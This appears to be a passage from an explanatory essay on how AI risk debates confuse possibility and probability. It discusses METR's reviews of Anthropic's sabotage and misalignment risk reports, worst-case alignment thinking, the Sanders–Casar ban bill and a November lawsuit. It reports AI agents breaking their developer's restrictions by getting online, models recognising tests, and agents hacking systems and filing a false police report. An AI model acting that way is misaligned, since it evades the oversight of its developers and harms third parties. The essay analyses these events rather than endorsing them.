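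Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble. Anthropic found the incidents with unintended internet access only when it looked back through its records after the events at OpenAI. The delay suggests that a record can look clean because nobody has searched it properly. It is only weak evidence of concealment, because Claude had not obviously tried to hide anything.

### METR's reviews

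METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the pilot in October 2025. The pilot covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and put the risk that their misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) found this evidence strongly reassuring about long and difficult plans, but less reassuring about other routes to harm.

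METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave its reviewers unredacted drafts of the report and other private material for the pilot. METR and an internal team both endorsed the rating, though each doubted some of the evidence and arguments.

The doubts grew over the following year. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, found problems in the reasoning, and warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken Anthropic's assessment of its behaviour. In May METR also criticised the staff survey.

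In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version would suppose.

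A reviewer can consistently judge that the risk of a catastrophe is low and that a catastrophe has not been ruled out. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance that it is 1 in 50. Her overall estimate is about 1 in 900, which she might reasonably call low. About nine-tenths of that estimate comes from the 1 in 50 possibility, which she has not been able to rule out. Her answer will be fairly comforting to someone who asks how likely a catastrophe is, but not to someone who asks whether Anthropic has excluded one.

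The reviewers agreed that the risk is low, but their reason was that the models lack ability, which is less reassuring than working safeguards would be. Safeguards may keep the risk low when a better model arrives, whereas each new model weakens an argument that relies on lack of ability. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so another "low" in the next report would be weaker evidence than it seems. Their own review was limited because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions.

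METR had much more access for its next review, on automated research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind that verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

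The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that people have begun to talk about auditing safety cases before there is enough to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards by arguing over it. Lewis's group could argue over the evidence in the *Reactor Safety Study* because Rasmussen's team had published its fault trees and failure rates along with its conclusions.

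## How do advocates on each side mix the two kinds of argument?

People who argue in public about AI often move from what could happen to what is likely, or back, without noticing. Five mistakes of this kind are common. Supporters and opponents of safety measures both make them, and most of the mistakes resemble a sensible argument.

### "Could" becomes "will"

Claims about what is possible tend to get stronger as people repeat them. When four non-profit groups sued the leading American AI companies in November 2026, they cited a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) summarises the paper as saying that AGI "could plausibly be developed by 2030" and could cause harms that "permanently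 destroy humanity". But in the headline of the *Fortune* article cited in the complaint's footnote, the paper "predicts" that AGI will match human skills by 2030. That is a stronger claim, because people normally expect what they predict, whereas even an outcome with a one-in-ten chance can be plausible.

Campaigners do this too. The full headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), one plaintiff's announcement of the suit, describes the companies' systems as ones "that Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". The complaint is worded more carefully, and includes "enabling" such weapons and attacks among the catastrophic risks. Its opening pages list several real cyberattacks by AI agents, but no biological weapon.

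Another example comes from a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March 2026 to stop the construction of AI data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists industry leaders who have "warned about catastrophic consequences". It cites Dario Amodei for writing that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough to handle it, and Elon Musk for saying that AI and robots will replace all jobs and that "working will be optional". Musk's statement sounds at least partly like a promise, although the document lists it as a warning.

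If the head of an AI company can't say whether society will cope with his product, that is alarming even without a probability, and writers of headlines and summaries may reasonably say so. But this is a possibility argument, and an honest account, however short, would keep his words and not add a likelihood he did not give. Similarly, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, so a report that it had found the model dangerous would have been wrong.

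Opponents can make the reverse mistake by restating "unlikely" as "ruled out". In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR judged the risk low but also found that the report could not confidently rule out misalignment, so either side could misrepresent the review by quoting only one of these findings.

### Ignorance becomes safety

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who worry about extinction claim to know too much. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He concludes that existential risk is "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and that "we should take the plunge".

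The blogger Scott Alexander accused him of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which goes from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, looks for a better version of the argument and tries out three, partly by imagining that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth:

- **Major inventions have never killed everyone, so AI probably won't.** There is no such record for alien starships, and for AI one could equally count the times that a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one. By Alexander's count this happened about a dozen times, and the earlier species died out each time.
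- **Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%.** This works only if the outcomes are equally likely. Otherwise, anyone could make the starship safer by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit.
- **Nobody has proved the danger, so we should assume it is zero.** Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and it did spread.

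These replies are good, but Alexander's rule for total uncertainty is weaker. He would give a 50% probability to a statement we know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". An even split like this depends on how we list the outcomes, and he made the same objection to the hundred scenarios. His 33% estimate of extinction from AI doesn't rely on this rule, since he reached it by thinking about the arguments.

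In his essay, Cowen also imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. His answer, which Alexander does not quote, is that we cannot stay where we are, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He argues that a country that refused AI would still face the upheaval and "quite possibly get nothing in return". He adds that AI may help with other existential risks, that America is in the lead, and that waiting could mean getting a "more Chinese" version of the problem. He sees no prospect of international cooperation.

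Cowen argues that going ahead with AI is a better gamble than stopping, which is different from saying that it is safe, so Alexander's label does not fit his argument. But the argument relies on forecasts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and that China will carry on if America stops. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, it is hard to see how Cowen can be confident of the first forecast. And even if AI development has to continue, there may be a safer way to do it.

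Some of Cowen's critics doubt that the danger from AI is as unpredictable as he thinks. Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* that once something more intelligent than people is in charge, most outcomes are bad by his values, even if we reject many of the detailed stories. If he is right, the scenarios that Cowen dismisses one by one add up to a large danger. One of his readers adds that an engineer can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

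Others accept the uncertainty and become more cautious because of it. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner rejects both "Shut it all down" and "Just go for it". He proposes a crash programme of alignment research, modelled on the American effort to develop Covid vaccines quickly. Cowen also supports alignment research and has paid for some of it, so the two disagree less in practice than they seem to.

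Two months after the dispute with Alexander, Cowen put his case in a form that is easier to defend. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argues that worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom because of a risk that is "far from certain". This puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which someone can accept without believing the risk is small. But nobody can use ignorance as evidence for only one side. As *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* puts it, the difficulty of predicting the future is an argument against extreme confidence "in either direction".

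### A worst-case method becomes a forecast

Alignment researchers often assume that a model is trying to deceive them, and outsiders may conclude that these researchers expect deception. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) to clear this up after noticing a mistake in his own thinking. The paper argues that there are several different reasons to assume the worst case, and that people often confuse them.

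One reason advocates mix arguments from possibility and probability is that an opponent may be looking for weaknesses. A model trying to steal data, for example, would search for a method that its monitors miss. If the model really is searching, the worst case is also a realistic prediction.

Another reason is that researchers want a solution that works whatever the facts turn out to be. Cryptographers design codes assuming that an enemy reads every message, even though they know most messages interest nobody. A reader of Shlegeris's post comments that the worst case is often far easier to think about than realistic cases, so researchers may also start there because they can make progress.

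These last two reasons are not evidence of how likely deception is. A school that holds a fire drill is not predicting a fire, so the drill is no reason to sell the building, and the absence of a fire afterward does not show that the drill was a mistake. Similarly, Anthropic's old rule was that it would "act as though" a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. This was a rule about which safeguards staff should use, not a finding about the model.

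*An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses "worst-case" in another sense, for work that aims to make particularly bad outcomes less likely rather than to make AI do what its users want. People may choose this work because those outcomes would be so terrible, even if they don't think them probable.

People can easily mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction, because some researchers do expect the worst. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced an interview with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by asking whether his "death sentence" scenario is a realistic prediction or "a worst-case thought experiment". Researchers can prevent this misunderstanding by saying which one they mean. In a worst-case test, if safeguards hold even against a model that testers have told to break them, that is good evidence of safety. If the safeguards fail, the test shows that a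 disaster is possible, but policymakers still need to know how likely a model is to try to break them.

### One side's worst case against the other's ordinary case

Suppose a government must choose between letting AI development continue and pausing it. Either choice usually does a little harm, but continuing could lead to a loss of control over AI, and pausing could let a reckless rival take the lead and then lose control.

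| Policy | Usual loss | Worst loss | Chance of the worst | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Continue | 10 | 10,000 | 2% | 209.8 |
| Pause | 50 | 10,000 | 1% | 149.5 |

A supporter of the pause can compare the 10,000 from continuing with the 50 from pausing and conclude that continuing would be foolish. An opponent can compare the 10,000 from pausing with the 10 from continuing and conclude the opposite. Both use true figures from the table. The expected loss is modestly lower for pausing, but it would be lower for continuing if the 2% and the 1% were swapped.

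In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, warns of bioweapons that "might result in the deaths of tens of millions of people" but does not mention any harm that a pause might do, such as delaying new medicines.

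The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes the bill, replied on the same day. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) dismisses many of the worst dangers as "speculative" and objects that the ban relies on "predictions about what AI might become". But ITIF also makes predictions. It predicts that more capable AI "could accelerate medical breakthroughs" and that a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage because China will not stop. These predictions may well be right, but they are as speculative as predictions of disaster. It is also strange for ITIF to object that letting China lead would not remove "the underlying risks", since it does not take those risks very seriously.

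Other opponents warn about regulation itself. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, describes two dangers. One is the "invisible graveyard", the people who die because rules delayed or prevented something that would have saved them. The other is a "regulatory ratchet", in which sensible rules create a bureaucracy that keeps growing. The essay mentions financial regulation after 2008 and aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It therefore favours avoiding new rules unless they are highly specific and their returns are directly visible.

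The ratchet is a possibility argument with real precedents, so it is worth considering. The demand for visible returns is harder to accept, because the people saved by a rule that prevents a catastrophe are as invisible as the people in the graveyard. The essay is fairer than many about competition with China, because it accepts that some safety measures might help America compete, just as cars with seat belts beat cars without them.

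Someone who compares unequal cases may believe that only one of the two disasters is credible. That position is legitimate but needs an argument, and the arguer should look as hard for the worst outcome of their own policy as for that of the other. Hansson's symmetry tests do this for outcomes known only to be possible. If rough probabilities are available, both sides can fill in the whole table.

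### A number that makes no difference

Suppose an advocate says that AI must be banned because it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Someone persuades her that the chance is 0.01%, and she answers that even 0.01% is too much when everyone's life is at stake. Her conclusion never depended on the 10% figure, though citing it made her argument sound like a probability argument.

The complaint in the November lawsuit may mix the two kinds of argument. It quotes Amodei as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Another passage, quoted by Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, protests that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all". This second passage argues from possibility, since a plaintiff could write it just as well if the chance were 0.025%.

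The argument may still be good, because a probability argument can still hold if its probability is cut a thousandfold, provided the break-even probability is lower still. A 0.025% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected two million deaths, worth $20 trillion at the American rate of $10 million a life. An advocate in this position would do better to say so, since it is much easier to show that a risk is above 0.01% than to defend a figure of 25%. If no probability, however small, would change her mind, she is making a possibility argument and needs to defend it as one.

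The same test works in the other direction. Alexander complains that Cowen never gives a number, and wonders whether a "distant possibility" means 33%, 5–10% or 1%. But Cowen's main argument is that AI is coming whatever America does, which he could argue at any of those probabilities. Likewise, someone who opposes a pause because China would carry on may hold the same view whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. The two sides then disagree about whether a pause would work, and arguing about the size of the risk would waste their time.

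### Advocates who keep the arguments apart

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that disaster is the expected result of building a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Developers train models instead of designing them part by part, so they don't choose a model's goals directly. Natural selection favored ancestors who had children, yet it produced people who love sweet food and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that differ from the intended ones in similarly unexpected ways. They argue that a superintelligence would pursue its goals with resources that people need to live, and that people would be unable to stop it.

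Yudkowsky's chess comparison also answers Cowen's point about prediction. He has often compared facing a much smarter AI to playing a far better chess player, where you can predict that you will lose even though you cannot predict your opponent's moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is consistent but could still be wrong, and it claims so much that it needs a great deal of evidence. It would be much weaker if researchers found that training reliably gives models the goals they intend, or that people could correct a superintelligence after it had made a few mistakes. *Wizards and prophets of AI* contrasts Yudkowsky's certainty with Cowen's view that we can't know, and treats the disagreement as mainly about what anyone can know. A government doesn't have to settle that disagreement before deciding on a measure, because an official who gives Yudkowsky and Soares only a 5% chance of being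 right still has that risk to weigh against the measure's cost.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith argues from much lower probabilities. He breaks the danger into six premises and states how likely he thinks each one is if the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---:|
| By 2070, people can affordably build powerful AI that plans and acts towards goals | 65% |
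| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. The figures are personal judgements, but the conclusion depends on them, so readers who disagree can change whichever number they think is wrong and recalculate. Someone who is now certain of the first premise gets about 8%, while someone who puts the third at 4% gets about 0.5%.

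### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar announced would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not yet released the full text, so the debate began with their stated reasons.

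The best evidence that advocates of safety measures have is the July incident at OpenAI, in which more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident shows that developers can lose control of many agents at once, which makes a more serious loss of control credible, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

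The argument about bioweapons gets weaker with each step. The sponsors say that AI has helped create new viruses, that it could therefore help develop new bioweapons, and that these weapons might kill tens of millions of people. Only the first has happened. The other two need evidence about how many people want such a weapon and whether they could make and spread it.

The sponsors also say that the bill holds companies "to their words". Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or delay development if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards. These promises were conditional, but the bill would stop everyone without deciding which companies had met the condition. The July incident is some reason to think that OpenAI had. Anthropic, however, had in February dropped its implied promise to pause. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator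 Bernie Sanders' office, concerns the earlier bill. It reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too, and that Amodei favours trying to slow down on a similar condition. Their remarks support an international agreement. The ban bill would make such agreements American policy, but it would pause development at home without waiting for one.

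The bill's reasons also don't cover its full scope. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or one that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The warnings about cataclysm support banning the first kind of system. An excellent AI office assistant might be the second kind, and some of today's models arguably are. The sponsors need to show that such systems are likely to become uncontrollable, or that nobody could tell in time which ones would.

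The pause is easier to defend than the ban. A possibility argument could support the pause by using the July incident to show that the danger is credible and applying a rule that accepts a limited delay to avoid irreversible harm. The delay would have to be limited in practice, but the summary sets no deadline for the agency. To justify a permanent ban, the sponsors would have to argue that superintelligence is likely to remain too dangerous however long people prepare for it.

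### The November lawsuit

The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. They name five practices they consider unlawful, including the development of AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. No court has ruled on the case.

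The complaint says the companies "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. The warnings it quotes in its opening pages are more varied than that.

| Source | Words quoted in the complaint | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | About 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Probability of a vaguely described harm |
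| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | Likelihood, without a number |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "civilization destruction" | Possibility |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "many important concerns" | Concern, without a likelihood |
| Anthropic's share prospectus | "the scale of harm that could result" | Size of the harm if it happens |

Only Amodei gives odds, and his 25% chance that the future goes really badly need not mean a 25% chance that everybody dies. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs add that, according to Amodei, this threat includes a large-scale biological attack. Their source is a news report from July 2023, two years older than the 25% estimate, so they have combined an earlier statement about what is possible with a later estimate of probability. Altman's remark dates from 2015, and he went on to say that there would be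 great companies in the meantime.

The plaintiffs can fairly reply that a company has good reason to play down the dangers of its products, so a court should take notice when its leaders admit them. This is partly true, but leaders can also impress investors by talking about world-changing power. The plaintiffs believe the companies' warnings but not their claims about precautions, so they need independent evidence for both positions. In the complaint, they say that science and outside experts support the warnings.

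The complaint's account of what AI agents have already done is more convincing. The agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge can consider these incidents without estimating the chance of extinction. By themselves, they support an order to keep agents under closer control or off the internet. To justify a halt to all new models, the plaintiffs add that the risks "will only rise" as the companies build more capable systems they don't understand. This claim about likelihood may be correct, but it assumes safeguards will not improve as fast as the models.

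The companies have been sued for not stopping AI development, and also for slowing it. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit that accuses four of them of harming their paying subscribers by illegally agreeing to slow development.

### Questions to ask

A reader can put the same questions to a senator, a think tank, a company or a plaintiff:

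1. **Does the argument say that the harm could happen or that it is likely?** If it quotes somebody else, did that person use the same verb?
2. **Which harm does the probability describe?** A 25% chance of things going badly is not a 25% chance of extinction, and a chance by 2030 is not a chance by 2100.
3. **If the harm is only possible, what makes it credible?** The advocate should also say how much we ought to give up because of a credible possibility.
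4. **How much would the proposed measure reduce the danger?** A large risk does not justify a measure that leaves it as large as before.
5. **What probability would change the conclusion?** If the answer is "none", the number is not part of the argument.
6. **Has the advocate looked for the worst outcome of their own policy?** If they count speculative benefits, they should count speculative harms too.
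7. **Does a lack of evidence count for only one side?** If nobody knows what will happen, nobody knows that it will be fine.
8. **Is a worst-case assumption a prediction or a way of testing a design?**
9. **Would a milder measure remove most of the danger?**
10. **What evidence would persuade the advocate to lift the restriction, or the opponent to accept one?**
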